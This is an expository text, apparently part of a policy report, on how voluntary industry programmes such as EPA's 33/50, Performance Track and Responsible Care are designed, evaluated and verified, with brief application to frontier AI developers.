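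The illustration counts reporting costs only under the programme, but a law might require the same reports. If it did, a company outside the programme would face a one-in-four chance of paying 120, or 30 on average. With a burden of 20 and no benefit, it would accept an effort of up to 3.2, and the range would reopen. Companies will probably object less to reports they expect to have to file anyway.

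The illustration also assumes that one company faces the threat alone, that it keeps its promises, that the odds of a law are fixed, and that joining removes the chance of a law. Each of these assumptions can be wrong.

### Free riders under an industry-wide target

Governments often threaten a whole industry with a rule unless it meets a collective target. If the industry meets the target, companies that did nothing escape the rule too. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, Segerson and Miceli's 1997 working paper, concludes that such free riding can make an agreement less likely.

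Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, are more optimistic that the target will be met, but less optimistic that companies will share the work of meeting it. Their example has two identical companies that each emit 10 units of pollution and earn a profit of $100. Cutting emissions by n units costs a company $n². The regulator wants total emissions of 16 and threatens a tax of $4 a unit if the companies fail. Under the tax, each would cut to 8 and keep $64 after paying it. If both volunteer, each cuts to 8 and keeps $96. If only one volunteers, it has to cut to 6 and keeps $84, while the other still emits 10 and keeps $100.

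A company earns more by staying out if it expects the other to volunteer ($100 against $96), and more by volunteering if it expects the other to stay out ($84 against $64). So exactly one joins. The industry meets the target, but the cut costs $16 in total, compared with $8 if the two companies shared it. With a tighter target of 12, a lone volunteer would earn only $36, the same as under the tax, so nobody joining also becomes a stable outcome.

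Dawson and Segerson extend this to any number of identical companies. The only group that meets the target and lasts is the smallest one whose members still do better by volunteering than by paying the tax. In a larger group, any member could leave without triggering the tax, so someone would. In the smallest group, every member knows that leaving would end the agreement. With ten companies like those in the example and a required cut of 20 units, four would join and cut 5 units each, at a total cost of $100. If all ten cut 2 units each, the total cost would be $40.

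That result depends on an explicit and certain threat. If companies see only a modest chance of a rule, or can't tell whether the group would survive without them, each has less reason to stay. Real companies also vary in size. A 1997 European Environment Agency survey, quoted by Dawson and Segerson, found a high degree of free riding by small and medium-sized companies when a trade association handled the agreement.

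The result also suits pollution better than some other hazards, because when harm depends on total emissions, four companies that join can make up for six that don't. If one careless company can cause an accident, a programme that attracts 40 per cent of an industry may leave most of the danger in place.

One remedy is to apply the reward or the threat to each company separately. Under Denmark's energy agreements, for example, a company that stayed out paid the full green tax. A clause that delays the programme until a stated share of the industry has signed may also help, because more companies' signatures would then decide whether it goes ahead, but it may also mean that the programme never starts.

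### Joining to signal quality

Some companies join without any threat of a rule, because they want customers, lenders or officials to know that they are safer than their rivals. Outsiders usually can't check this, and a less safe company can easily make the same claim. *Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash, 2013) treats a voluntary programme as a club that solves this problem. Members must meet its obligations, and in return they can use its name. The reputation they gain is a "club good", which means that the programme can withhold it from non-members and that one member's use of it leaves no less for the others.

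This makes *B* depend on the design. Stricter obligations make the club's name worth more, because membership is then better evidence of good practice, but they also raise the cost of joining and put companies off. Early growth makes the name more valuable to every member because more people have heard of the programme. Growth stops helping at some point, since membership no longer identifies the good companies once every company has joined. Potoski and Prakash give the LEED green building scheme as one way round the difficulty, because its four tiers, from Certified to Platinum, let companies choose how much to do and claim credit accordingly.

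Companies also have to trust the sponsor. Once they have spent money to qualify, leaving is expensive, and the sponsor could exploit that by tightening the terms. Customers and advocates worry instead that the sponsor will build a reputation for strictness and then quietly relax the rules. Potoski and Prakash suggest that sponsors make it politically difficult for themselves to change the terms later, which would reassure both groups.

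None of this produces a benefit unless someone outside the club rewards safety, for example by buying from members or inspecting them less. A designer can ask likely customers and insurers before launch whether they would do so. A club's reputation can also attract firms with poor safety practices that want to look better, and this adverse selection may explain the poor record of Responsible Care's members.

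### Joining to head off a law

Some evidence supports Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's model, in which companies act voluntarily to deter a campaign for a law. In the version published in 2000, they tested the model on releases of toxic chemicals, measuring the threat of a law by the growth of conservation groups, and found that a larger threat led companies to cut their releases. Growing conservation groups could also mean more pressure from customers and neighbours, so fear of a law may not be the only cause of the cuts.

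The joining condition treats the chance of a law as fixed, but voluntary effort can change it. In *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* (Glachant, 2003), lobbying determines that chance. In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, a regulator must instead spend effort to get a law through the legislature. The more a company has already done voluntarily, the less the regulator gains from a law, so it tries less hard and the law is less likely to pass. This also weakens the regulator's threat if it then negotiates a voluntary target. Early self-regulation leaves society worse off when the regulator goes on to negotiate an agreement, but better off when legislation is its only tool. If the regulator can influence how strict the law is but not whether it passes, early self-regulation makes no difference to welfare.

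This is the advocates' fear that a weak programme will make a strong law less likely later, and the earlier numbers can illustrate it. Suppose a programme lowers the chance of a rule from 0.25 to 0.10. Advocates still have some chance of getting the full effort of 10, so they accept a voluntary effort of 1.7 or more. Companies still run some risk of the rule on top of what they have promised, so they accept at most 4.1. If the programme doesn't change the chance, advocates lose nothing by accepting any effort, however small, and companies that get no other benefit have no reason to make any effort.

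When the threat of a law is the only reason to join, companies put in effort to make that law less likely, which is the outcome advocates fear. A designer who wants to keep a law possible has to offer companies something else, such as an exemption or faster approval, and has to expect less effort from them if that reward is small.

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2017) suggests that companies' voluntary programmes can reduce support for stricter government regulation. In its experiments, voters, environmental activists and government officials received information about such programmes. Relatively modest programmes reduced support in all three groups, but only when nearly every company in the industry had joined. The effect may not carry over to a real campaign, where opponents would point out the programme's weaknesses.

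If the condition about near-universal membership holds outside the experiment, advocates should worry most about pledges that a trade association imposes on all its members. An open programme with many free riders will probably do less to reduce demand for a law, and its low participation may become an argument for one, as slowly happened with nanomaterials in the United States.

### The nanomaterial programmes and the 2017 rule

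Nanomaterials are substances engineered at a scale of up to about 100 billionths of a metre, where a familiar chemical can behave differently. Companies were already selling them in the mid-2000s, but regulators knew little about which ones were on sale or how toxic they might be. The British environment department opened a voluntary reporting scheme for them in September 2006. By late 2008 it had received 11 submissions, nine from industry and two from universities.

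The EPA launched its Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program in January 2008 with two levels. The Basic Program asked companies to submit what they already knew about their materials within six months. The In-Depth Program asked them to pay for new safety tests under a plan agreed with the agency. The EPA approached more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations directly, so lack of awareness probably explains only part of the low participation that followed.

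EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009) gives the results.

| | Late July 2008 | 8 December 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and associations reporting to the Basic Program | 16 | 29 |
| Materials they reported | 91 | 123 |
| Companies in the In-Depth Program | 1 | 4 |

Another seven companies had promised to report. The EPA compared the submissions it had received by September with a commercial database of nanomaterials for sale and an inventory of consumer products by the Wilson Center, a research institute. It estimated that companies had not reported about 90 per cent of the nanomaterials likely to be on the market and nearly two-thirds of the chemicals they were made from. The figures differ because the EPA counted each nanoscale form of a chemical as a separate material, so two particle sizes of titanium dioxide, for example, counted as two.

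These estimates are rough. The outside lists included foreign suppliers and products such as cosmetics that the relevant law does not cover, which would make the gap look too large. They also left out some kinds of material, and the EPA was not sure that participants had reported everything they made.

Companies mostly reported information that was easy to provide, usually a material's properties, its uses and the precautions taken in handling it. Very few submissions included studies of toxicity or of what happens to the material in the environment. Few companies joined the In-Depth Program, and the EPA concluded from this that most were not inclined to test their materials voluntarily.

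The pattern fits the joining condition. The EPA could already have made companies report under the Toxic Substances Control Act, the main US law on industrial chemicals, but it had chosen to ask first, so a company had little immediate reason to expect a rule if it ignored the request. Some companies sent in existing data, which was cheap, but almost none volunteered for testing, which was expensive. Every company shared the main benefit, including those that sent nothing. WilmerHale's *US EPA Asks Nanomaterial Firms to Submit Hazard and Exposure Data* (2008), a law firm's briefing for companies, described a common interest in the programme's success, because better data would give the EPA a sounder basis for later decisions.

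Joining also carried a legal risk not included in the illustration. Reviewing nanomaterials helped the EPA find several makers of carbon nanotubes and fullerenes, two forms of carbon, that should have notified it under the existing law on new chemicals, so a company unsure of its legal position had good reason to keep quiet.

The EPA nonetheless judged the programme a success at the halfway point, because it had obtained data it would not otherwise have had within a year. Advocates disagreed. The Environmental Defense Fund, in *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data Needed to Determine Safety* (2009), stressed that the submissions covered less than a tenth of the materials likely to be in production. Shudtz (2009), in *Out of Hibernation*, welcomed the agency's new interest in using its legal powers. The agency said in the interim report that it would consider one rule requiring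 companies to report on production, uses and exposure, and another requiring tests.

In January 2017 the EPA published a reporting rule under the section of the act that it had named in 2009. The rule took effect that August and required companies that made or processed nanoscale versions of existing chemicals to report on them once, giving production volumes, uses, exposure and any health and environmental data they already had, and to report new forms in advance. It therefore made mandatory the reporting that some companies had been willing to do voluntarily, but it did not require new tests, which nearly all had refused to run.

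For advocates, the case gives mixed evidence on whether a weak programme prevents a law. Low participation didn't protect the industry from a rule, partly because the EPA had promised to publish an interim report after a year and had estimated how many materials were missing. If it had published only the 123 materials it received, the programme would have looked much more successful. But the agency held its first public meeting on a voluntary scheme in June 2005, and the rule took effect more than twelve years later. Nobody can say how much sooner it would have come without the programme. Meanwhile, companies selling nanoscale forms of existing chemicals could stay out of the programme without any general duty to report them.

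## Setting obligations and measuring whether they changed anything

The EPA could estimate how much its nanomaterials programme had missed because it could compare the submissions with outside lists of products. Most voluntary programmes have no such outside data. Whether anyone can later tell what a programme changed depends heavily on how its sponsor words the obligations and which figures it collects before launch.

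### Choices in writing an obligation

An obligation can specify an outcome, such as pounds of a chemical released, or a procedure, such as running a management system. Outcomes are closer to what the public cares about, but they also change for reasons unrelated to the programme. For example, a factory that makes less usually pollutes less. A company can also shift harm into a category the programme doesn't measure. The 33/50 programme counted waste sent away for treatment or disposal but not waste sent for recycling or energy recovery, according to the agency's final record, EPA (1999). If the counted waste falls while the uncounted waste rises, companies may only have changed where they send the waste.

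Procedures suit hazards whose outcomes are rare or hard to measure, which is why frontier AI frameworks consist largely of procedures. Procedures fail when they exist mainly on paper. Performance Track required each member to have an environmental management system, meaning internal routines for obeying the law and reducing pollution. Application forms seldom revealed problems with these systems, but when EPA staff visited 24 members in 2003, they found that 15 had substandard systems.

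A programme can also set either a numerical target or an aspiration. Observers can test whether companies meet a numerical target, but the sponsor may set it at a level companies would have reached anyway. This seems to have happened in Britain, where about 12,000 industrial sites had climate agreements that let them either cut emissions or buy emission rights from others. Emissions in the first two years were well below the targets, and the rights were cheap and rarely traded, which suggests that few companies found the targets hard to meet. Darnall and Sides pooled nine evaluations and linked disappointing results to weak goals, according to Environmental Protection's *Study* (2008). Darnall argued that specific, challenging goals lead to better performance.

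When a programme's commitments are only aspirations, people can dispute whether it failed. The EPA's Performance Track asked members for "significant" commitments without saying how large they should be or what would count as success. The EPA's Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog, checked 30 members and found that only two had met all their commitments. The EPA replied that many of these were "stretch goals" and that members had met more than half of the individual commitments.

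A sponsor must also decide who is responsible for meeting a target. Companies can free ride on an industry-wide target because no single company answers for a shortfall. Separate company targets avoid this, but each company can then choose an easy one. About 86 per cent of the 1,228 Performance Track commitments in one annual report concerned waste, energy, air emissions, water or materials, and cuts in most of these also save a company money.

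The baseline year determines how much past work counts. An early baseline rewards companies that acted before the programme, but it also inflates the programme's results. A late one avoids that, but companies that expect it may postpone improvements until they can count them. The worst arrangement is to let each participant choose its own baseline. *Evaluating Voluntary Programs in the United States* (Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih, 2007) describes a federal register of greenhouse gas reductions that let participants choose the baseline year, report on one project or the whole company, and count reductions in total emissions or in emissions per unit of output. A growing company could therefore report a real reduction while its total emissions rose. Readers can detect this only if they also have the company's total emissions for several years.

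### What 33/50 achieved on paper

The 33/50 programme set a numerical target for the whole country and encouraged each company to choose its own goal. The EPA measured progress with the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register to which large users of toxic chemicals must report by law. The agency used 1988 as the baseline because that was the latest year with data when officials designed the programme.

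In March 1991 the EPA wrote to the chief executives of the roughly 500 companies with the largest releases, and 64 per cent of the companies joined. It invited thousands of smaller companies that summer and over the next three years, and fewer than 14 per cent of those joined. The 1,294 companies that eventually took part were only 13 per cent of those eligible, but they had produced more than 60 per cent of the 1988 releases, so inviting the largest polluters first worked well.

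Members received certificates and favourable publicity. The EPA called participation "enforcement neutral" in a 1992 document quoted by Innes and Sam (2008). Whether a firm joined did not affect how much inspection or scrutiny it faced.

Releases of the 17 chemicals fell from about 1.5 billion pounds in 1988 to 748 million in 1994, which met the 50 per cent target a year early. By 1995 they had fallen 55 per cent. The EPA credited the reduction mainly to participants' efforts.

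The agency's own figures make that hard to accept in full. Releases in 1991, the year of the first invitations, were already 32 per cent below 1988, so industry had almost reached the 1992 target before the programme could have had much effect. The pledges the EPA could measure against 1988 came to 370 million pounds, about half the reduction the national target required. That figure is a lower bound, because some companies made general promises or used other baselines.

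Binding law also contributed to the reductions. Two of the 17 chemicals deplete the ozone layer, and the United States banned their production from 1996 under the Montreal Protocol. Releases of one, the solvent 1,1,1-trichloroethane, fell by 88 per cent between 1988 and 1995. The other 15 chemicals also met the 50 per cent target, but their releases had fallen by 40 per cent since 1990, compared with 47 per cent for all 17 and 25 per cent for the inventory's other chemicals.

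Congress's audit office, the GAO, reached a similar view before the programme ended. Its *Toxic Substances* (1994) found that 40 per cent of the reductions so far had happened before the programme existed and that 26 per cent came from companies outside it. The two shares overlap because companies outside the programme were also making reductions before 1991.

### From a headline to a difference

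A programme's headline figure can overstate its effect. In an invented example, participants release 100 units in the baseline year, 70 when the programme starts and 50 when it ends. The sponsor announces a 50 per cent cut, but 30 units of that cut came before launch. After launch, participants' releases fall by 28.6 per cent, from 70 to 50, while those of similar companies outside the programme fall by 21.4 per cent, from 70 to 55.

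The difference is about 7 percentage points. Without the programme, participants would probably have ended at 55, as non-participants did, so joining removed 5 units, a tenth of the headline reduction.

A change in the law can shrink the difference further. Suppose that 3 of the participants' 70 units at launch were a chemical that a new law then eliminated, and that the outsiders never used it. Without that chemical, the participants' total falls from 67 to 50, a reduction of 25.4 per cent, and the difference drops to 4 points.

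Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that, without the programme, participants would have improved at the same rate as outsiders, so it overstates the effect if participants were already improving faster. Annual rates calculated from the EPA's 33/50 totals allow a rough check.

| | Releases in 1988 (million pounds) | 1990 | 1995 | Average fall per year, 1988–90 | Average fall per year, 1990–95 |
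|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 935 | 743 | 338 | 10.8% | 14.6% |
| Non-participants | 562 | 522 | 335 | 3.6% | 8.5% |

Between 1990 and 1995 participants cut their releases by 55 per cent and non-participants by 36 per cent. But participants had already been improving about 7 percentage points a year faster than non-participants before the programme, and during it they improved about 6 points a year faster. On these totals, joining did not widen the yearly gap.

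This check is crude because two years is a short time to judge a trend and the totals include the ozone-depleting chemicals. Non-members more than doubled their rate of improvement after 1990. If they did so because they feared regulation or copied members' techniques, the comparison understates what the programme achieved.

### Why the evaluations disagree

Economists have reached conflicting results when using data on individual companies and plants to isolate the programme's effect. Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, studied companies in the US chemical industry between 1991 and 1993. After correcting for the fact that certain kinds of company were more likely to join, they found that participation led to a statistically significant fall in releases. Participation also lowered companies' current return on investment but raised their expected long-run profitability.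 The short-run cost is some evidence that members were doing real work to cut releases.

Shanti Gamper-Rabindran's *Did the EPA's Voluntary Industrial Toxics Program Reduce Emissions?* (2006) looked at individual plants, excluded the two ozone-depleting chemicals, and found that participation led to higher emissions. Resources treated this result as a reason to doubt the programme's success. One weakness of the study is that Gamper-Rabindran had no data on which plants had signed up, and so counted every plant owned by a participating company as a participant.

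Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, studied manufacturers that the EPA had invited to join its programme in 1991, across 19 industry groups. (This is Neha Khanna, not Madhu Khanna, who co-wrote the 1999 paper.) They concluded that the programme may have attracted some of the worst polluters, but that the decline in emissions between 1991 and 1995 was a trend independent of the programme.

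Vidovic and Khanna later obtained records of which plants had made their own commitments. Their 2011 paper, *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, compared 2,034 plants belonging to 197 participating companies. Plants that had committed individually reduced their releases no more than the others did. But this design cannot detect a company-wide effect. If a chief executive signed up and then ordered every plant to cut releases, all the plants would improve together and there would be no difference between them to measure.

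Some of the evidence since then has been positive. *Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program* (2012) found that participants reduced releases significantly faster than non-participants, though the effect was smaller with company-level participation data. *Inducing Pollution Prevention Adoption* reports that participants were 38 per cent more likely to adopt pollution-prevention practices, which the EPA had wanted companies to use instead of only treating waste after producing it.

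Differences in design explain some of the disagreement. The 1999 paper covers one industry and the first few years, while the 2007 paper covers 19 industry groups over the programme's whole life. If members made cuts early that other companies made a little later, the shorter study would find an effect and the longer one might not. Including the ozone-depleting chemicals can also inflate the programme's measured effect, because the production ban would have forced companies to cut them anyway.

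Self-selection is the hardest problem, because evaluators can correct only for observable differences between joiners and outsiders. Together, the studies make it likely that 33/50 changed some companies' practices and brought some cuts forward, but they do not support crediting it with anything close to a 50 per cent reduction.

### Performance Track and the missing comparison

Researchers could debate the effect of 33/50 because non-participants also had to report their releases. For Performance Track, however, the EPA collected detailed results only from members.

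The agency launched the programme in 2000 to recognise "top" environmental performers. Applicants needed a management system, a good compliance record, evidence of past improvements, contact with their local community, and normally four new goals that went beyond the law. The EPA admitted 783 of 1,044 applicants. Its staff judged each applicant against these criteria but never compared it with similar facilities, so they could not know whether it was a top performer.

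Coglianese and Nash (2014) tried to answer this question in *Performance Track's Postmortem*. Among applicants, the facilities that the EPA admitted released fewer toxic chemicals than those it did not admit. Members' results were less impressive when compared with their industries. The Inspector General had found that 22 of 27 members released less than their sector's average, but 13 of 35 had more compliance problems than average. This record was decent but fell short of what the EPA had advertised.

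Coglianese and Nash also compared five members with five closely matched facilities that had never applied, and surveyed a much larger group. Members differed from the others mainly in how much they valued government recognition and contact with outsiders. Managers at member facilities described joining as "easy" because they already did much of what the programme required. The EPA nonetheless reported members' improvements as the programme's results, including 2.87 billion gallons of water saved.

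Environmental groups had been attacking the programme since 2005, objecting that the EPA was relaxing inspections for facilities that had not earned it, some of which were increasing their toxic releases. In December 2008 Lisa Jackson, soon to become head of the EPA, called it "just one of those window-dressing programs that has little value". She announced its end in March 2009, and it officially closed that May.

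Performance Track lost the support of advocates and then of the EPA's leadership, but it did not lose companies' support as AV STEP did. It still had 547 members, and some of them helped to set up a successor outside government. Better data might not have saved it, because some EPA staff also thought that voluntary programmes took resources away from regulation.

### How large the effects usually are

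Richard Morgenstern and William Pizer compared seven programmes and found effects of up to 28 per cent. The highest figure came from 33/50, while the energy and climate programmes all had effects below 10 per cent. If the later, negative evaluations of 33/50 are right, the top of the range is much lower.

Even small effects may not last. Members of Climate Wise, the EPA's programme on industrial greenhouse gases, at first used about as much fuel as similar companies outside it and slightly more electricity, but after two years there was no detectable difference. Resources for the Future's *The Performance of Voluntary Climate Programs* estimates that Climate Wise and the federal emissions register probably affected energy spending by less than 5 per cent. Morgenstern and Pizer, in *The Effectiveness of Voluntary Environmental Programs*, suggest that the most cooperative companies join first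 and make the most profitable improvements early, which leaves smaller gains for later years.

They also found that rewards and penalties increased the number of participants more than what each one achieved. The British, Danish and Japanese programmes offered stronger incentives than Climate Wise or the German pledge, but their effects per participant were only slightly larger. Their main advantage was that they covered far more of the industry.

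### Making participation measurable

A programme's direct effect is roughly the participants' share of the harm multiplied by the extra improvement each participant makes, and a list of signatories doesn't include either number. In 1990 the companies that joined 33/50 produced 59 per cent of the releases it covered. The programme reduced the national total by about 3 per cent if joining cut their releases by 5 per cent, and by about 16 per cent if joining cut them by 28 per cent.

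A sponsor can publish the share of the hazard that participants account for, along with a strict rule on what counts as joining. The EPA recognised a parent company as a participant in its 33/50 programme even if only one of its plants took part, which made participation look broader than it was.

Measuring whether a programme changed what companies do takes preparation. Before launch, the sponsor should publish a forecast of what companies would do without the programme, including any changes that existing law will force. The sponsor should also record each participant's position on the day that company joins, even if the programme uses an earlier baseline to reward past work.

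Measuring a programme's effect also requires the same figures from companies outside it, which have no duty to supply them. A mandatory reporting law solves this, as the Toxics Release Inventory did for the EPA's 33/50 programme. Without one, a sponsor with more applicants than it can handle could admit them in random order and use those still waiting as the comparison group. The EPA invited companies to 33/50 in waves but started with the largest polluters, so the early and late groups were too different for a simple comparison.

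These statistics don't work well in an industry with only a handful of companies, such as frontier AI. The five matched pairs in the Performance Track research suggest a more modest method, which is to establish what each participant was already doing or had already planned, then look for something it did only because of the obligation. For an AI developer, that might be a test it would otherwise have skipped or a release it delayed. This requires dated internal records and someone outside the company who can read them.

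## Checking participants and removing those that fail

A sponsor has four main ways to check whether participants keep their promises, and companies have ways round all of them.

| Check | Who usually pays | What it can catch | How a company evades it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | The company, in staff time | Gaps that the company admits | Rating itself generously |
| Peer review | Members, in managers' time | Weak systems that people in the trade would recognise | Declining a review, or relying on colleagues' reluctance to punish it |
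| Paid independent assessor | The company, in fees | False claims, if the assessor tests them | Hiring a lenient assessor, narrowing the scope, or behaving well on the day of the visit |
| Government inspection | Taxpayers | Breaches of the law, which the inspector can punish | Behaving well when it expects a visit, or counting on inspectors having too many sites |

The US chemical industry's Responsible Care programme began with self-reports, added peer review and finally required outside certification.

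### Responsible Care's self-reports

The six codes of Responsible Care, which dates from 1988, contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Members had to keep reducing their waste but chose their own targets. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* points out that a member could have met this requirement by using less office paper.

Every year each member rated its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result. At first only the consultant who compiled the totals knew how any one company was doing, according to Nash in *Industry Codes of Practice*. From 1996 the board gave a committee the names of companies that were falling behind, and board members and staff urged them to do more, an approach one board member called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Some companies reportedly resigned under the pressure, but the association said it had never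 expelled any.

### Whether members did better

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, by Andrew King and Michael Lenox, uses Toxics Release Inventory data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 companies. It weights 246 chemicals by toxicity and compares each plant's releases with the level expected for its size and branch of the industry. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members, as adverse selection predicts. Large companies and those with well-known names were also more likely to belong.

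King and Lenox found that members of Responsible Care improved more slowly than other companies. The difference was statistically significant in the simpler comparisons but not when they looked at changes within the same company, which dep
ends on the relatively few companies that joined or left during the period. This is better evidence that Responsible Care failed to speed up its members' improvement than that it slowed it down. Members may also have reported their releases more carefully than other companies, which would have made them look dirtier.

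*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) covered a longer period, 1988 to 2001, and 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies. It also dealt more thoroughly with self-selection by using the characteristics of a company's other plants to predict whether the company would join. For example, political pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow to join, but would not directly reduce pollution at a Dow plant in Louisiana.

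Plants whose owners belonged to Responsible Care had 15.9 per cent more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants whose owners did not, a difference equal to about four years of the industry's usual reductions. The exact size of the effect is uncertain, because Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier version of the study with fewer plants, found no reduction on average and increases of 7 to 9 per cent only in some tests. The method also assumes that cleaner techniques at one plant do not spread to the owner's other plants.

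The programme looks much better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimate that participation prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69 per cent. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave an estimate of only 0.66 accidents.

One likely reason for the contrast is that accidents are expensive for the company and hard to hide, so managers had their own reasons to follow the safety codes. Routine releases rarely attract the same attention. Nash describes interviews by Howard and colleagues at 16 medium-sized companies, which found a similar pattern. The companies varied widely in how much they changed their internal practices, but nearly all did more with their local communities, and all 16 had begun to audit the companies that transported their chemicals.

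### Peer review

In the mid-1990s the association began offering members a review of their management systems. A consultancy, Verrico Associates, assembled each team from chemical industry managers and selected outsiders, including someone from the community. The team questioned panels of staff, walked round the plant, and talked to neighbours, suppliers and distributors. The team could confirm that a company had a written plan for transport accidents, for example, but it did not judge whether the plan would work.

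The reviewed company owned the report and decided who saw it. Reviews were also optional, and only about half the members had been reviewed by July 2000. Ford, which wanted its main suppliers to have certified environmental systems, doubted that the reviews were adequate and pressed for an independent audit.

Peer review seems to have worked better in the US nuclear industry. King and Lenox cite Joseph Rees, who studied the industry's own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and judged it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. Its members knew that the government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, could act if they ignored their peers. The institute twice gave the commission its assessment, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. The institute also had an easier task than the chemical association, because it dealt with fewer companies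 and regulation limited the competition between them.

### Expulsion

Competition law makes it risky for a trade association to fine its members, so expulsion is usually its strongest penalty. The National Association of Chemical Distributors, which represents companies that store and deliver chemicals, was more willing to expel members than the manufacturers' association was.

Nash describes how the distributors' association tightened its checks. From 1994 members had to send their environmental policies to an outside verifier, and in 1995 the association removed three companies that refused. In 1998 it voted to require site audits by a single outside firm, and it removed nine companies that would not accept them. By April 2000 the firm had completed more than 120 audits and had found that three companies needed a second one. Such companies had a year to correct the problems and had to pay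 for the repeat audit.

All twelve companies lost their membership for refusing a check. A sponsor can prove a refusal easily, so it can act without a long argument about the company's performance. But the association kept the names secret, so customers and neighbours could not respond to the expulsions.

Lenox and Nash studied whether penalties such as expulsion affect who joins, comparing four trade association programmes with data on more than 4,000 US companies in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. Companies that polluted more were more likely to join at least one of the programmes, while cleaner companies were more likely to join another. Lenox reports that the programmes that avoided disproportionately attracting heavier polluters had a history of expelling members, and the less successful ones did not.

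Four programmes are too few to show that expulsion caused the difference in results. The distributors' association, for instance, tightened its checks when the manufacturers supplying its members were already auditing them and could switch to other distributors. This commercial pressure could both make the association stricter and improve its members' conduct.

Expulsion is also a weak threat against the companies that matter most. Lenox thinks Responsible Care would probably have collapsed if its leading members, such as Dow and DuPont, had left.

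### Outside certification from 2005

By 2002 the chemical industry was answering King and Lenox's research by pointing to reforms. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes the reply that a "modernized management system" had replaced the old codes. King later described the research as having had a direct role in improving the programme, citing a federal government report, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*

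The main reform was compulsory certification, which the association announced in 2002 and launched in 2005. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) describe the system in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*. Accredited audit firms examined each member's headquarters and plants. Members had to complete their first audits by the end of 2007 and renew their certificates every three years.

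*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019), the published version of the study, used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. It compared the change in members' emissions after certification became compulsory with the change at chemical plants outside Responsible Care, and corrected for self-selection. On average, certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions.

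One explanation is that the auditors certified management systems, so a plant could have a sound procedure for setting pollution goals and still set easy ones. Certification may also have had little left to add, because the law already covered much of the programme. Vidovic and colleagues cite an estimate that laws and regulations covered 75 per cent of Responsible Care's original activities by 2002, compared with 13 per cent in 1988. Their draft also counts members as certified from 2005, although some did not have to finish their audits until late 2007, which could hide a small effect.

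The association modelled its certificate on ISO 14001, the international standard for environmental management systems, and studies of that standard have had more mixed results. The two that Vidovic and colleagues consider the most systematic, one by Potoski and Prakash and one by Toffel, found that certified plants reduced their pollution more than others did. A study by King and colleagues found no link between certification and lower emissions.

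### The Gujarat audit experiment

An assessor can be formally independent and still rely for income on the company it assesses. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to hire outside auditors, who measure pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator. Audit teams must have particular science and engineering degrees and renew their certification every two years. An audit firm can work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator can strike off auditors who file inaccurate reports.

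But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480), while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors probably skipped some of the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the regulator's help. Their sample was all 473 plants subject to these private audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose about half at random for a new system, which ran for the audit years 2009 and 2010 and had four parts:

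- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

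The remaining plants continued to hire their own auditors. Late in the second year the colleges repeated readings at a sample of these plants too, so the researchers could measure false reporting under both systems.

Under the old system, auditors reported about 85 per cent of readings as within the legal limit, but the repeat checks showed that the true figure was 56 per cent. For airborne particles, 73 per cent of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the repeat readings. The auditors were apparently inventing results that would pass without attracting attention.

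The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from the system itself rather than from attracting more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one. The reduction came mainly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator reserving its harshest penalties for plants far above the limits. A few very dirty plants under the old system raised the estimate, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap extreme readings.

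The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay had its own effect. The changes also support one another. Randomly assigned auditors could still accept bribes if nobody repeated their readings, and auditors who faced repeat checks could still gain from a reputation for leniency if plants hired them. NHTSA's AV STEP proposal would have banned fees that depended on the result but let each company hire its own assessor.

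Repeat checks work better when auditors have something to lose. Suppose a company offers an auditor $1,000 for a false report, and a repeat check has a one-in-five chance of exposing it. The auditor gains on average by lying unless exposure would cost them more than $5,000. An auditor who barely breaks even has little to lose, but one with steady, properly paid work from a central pool could lose several years of income.

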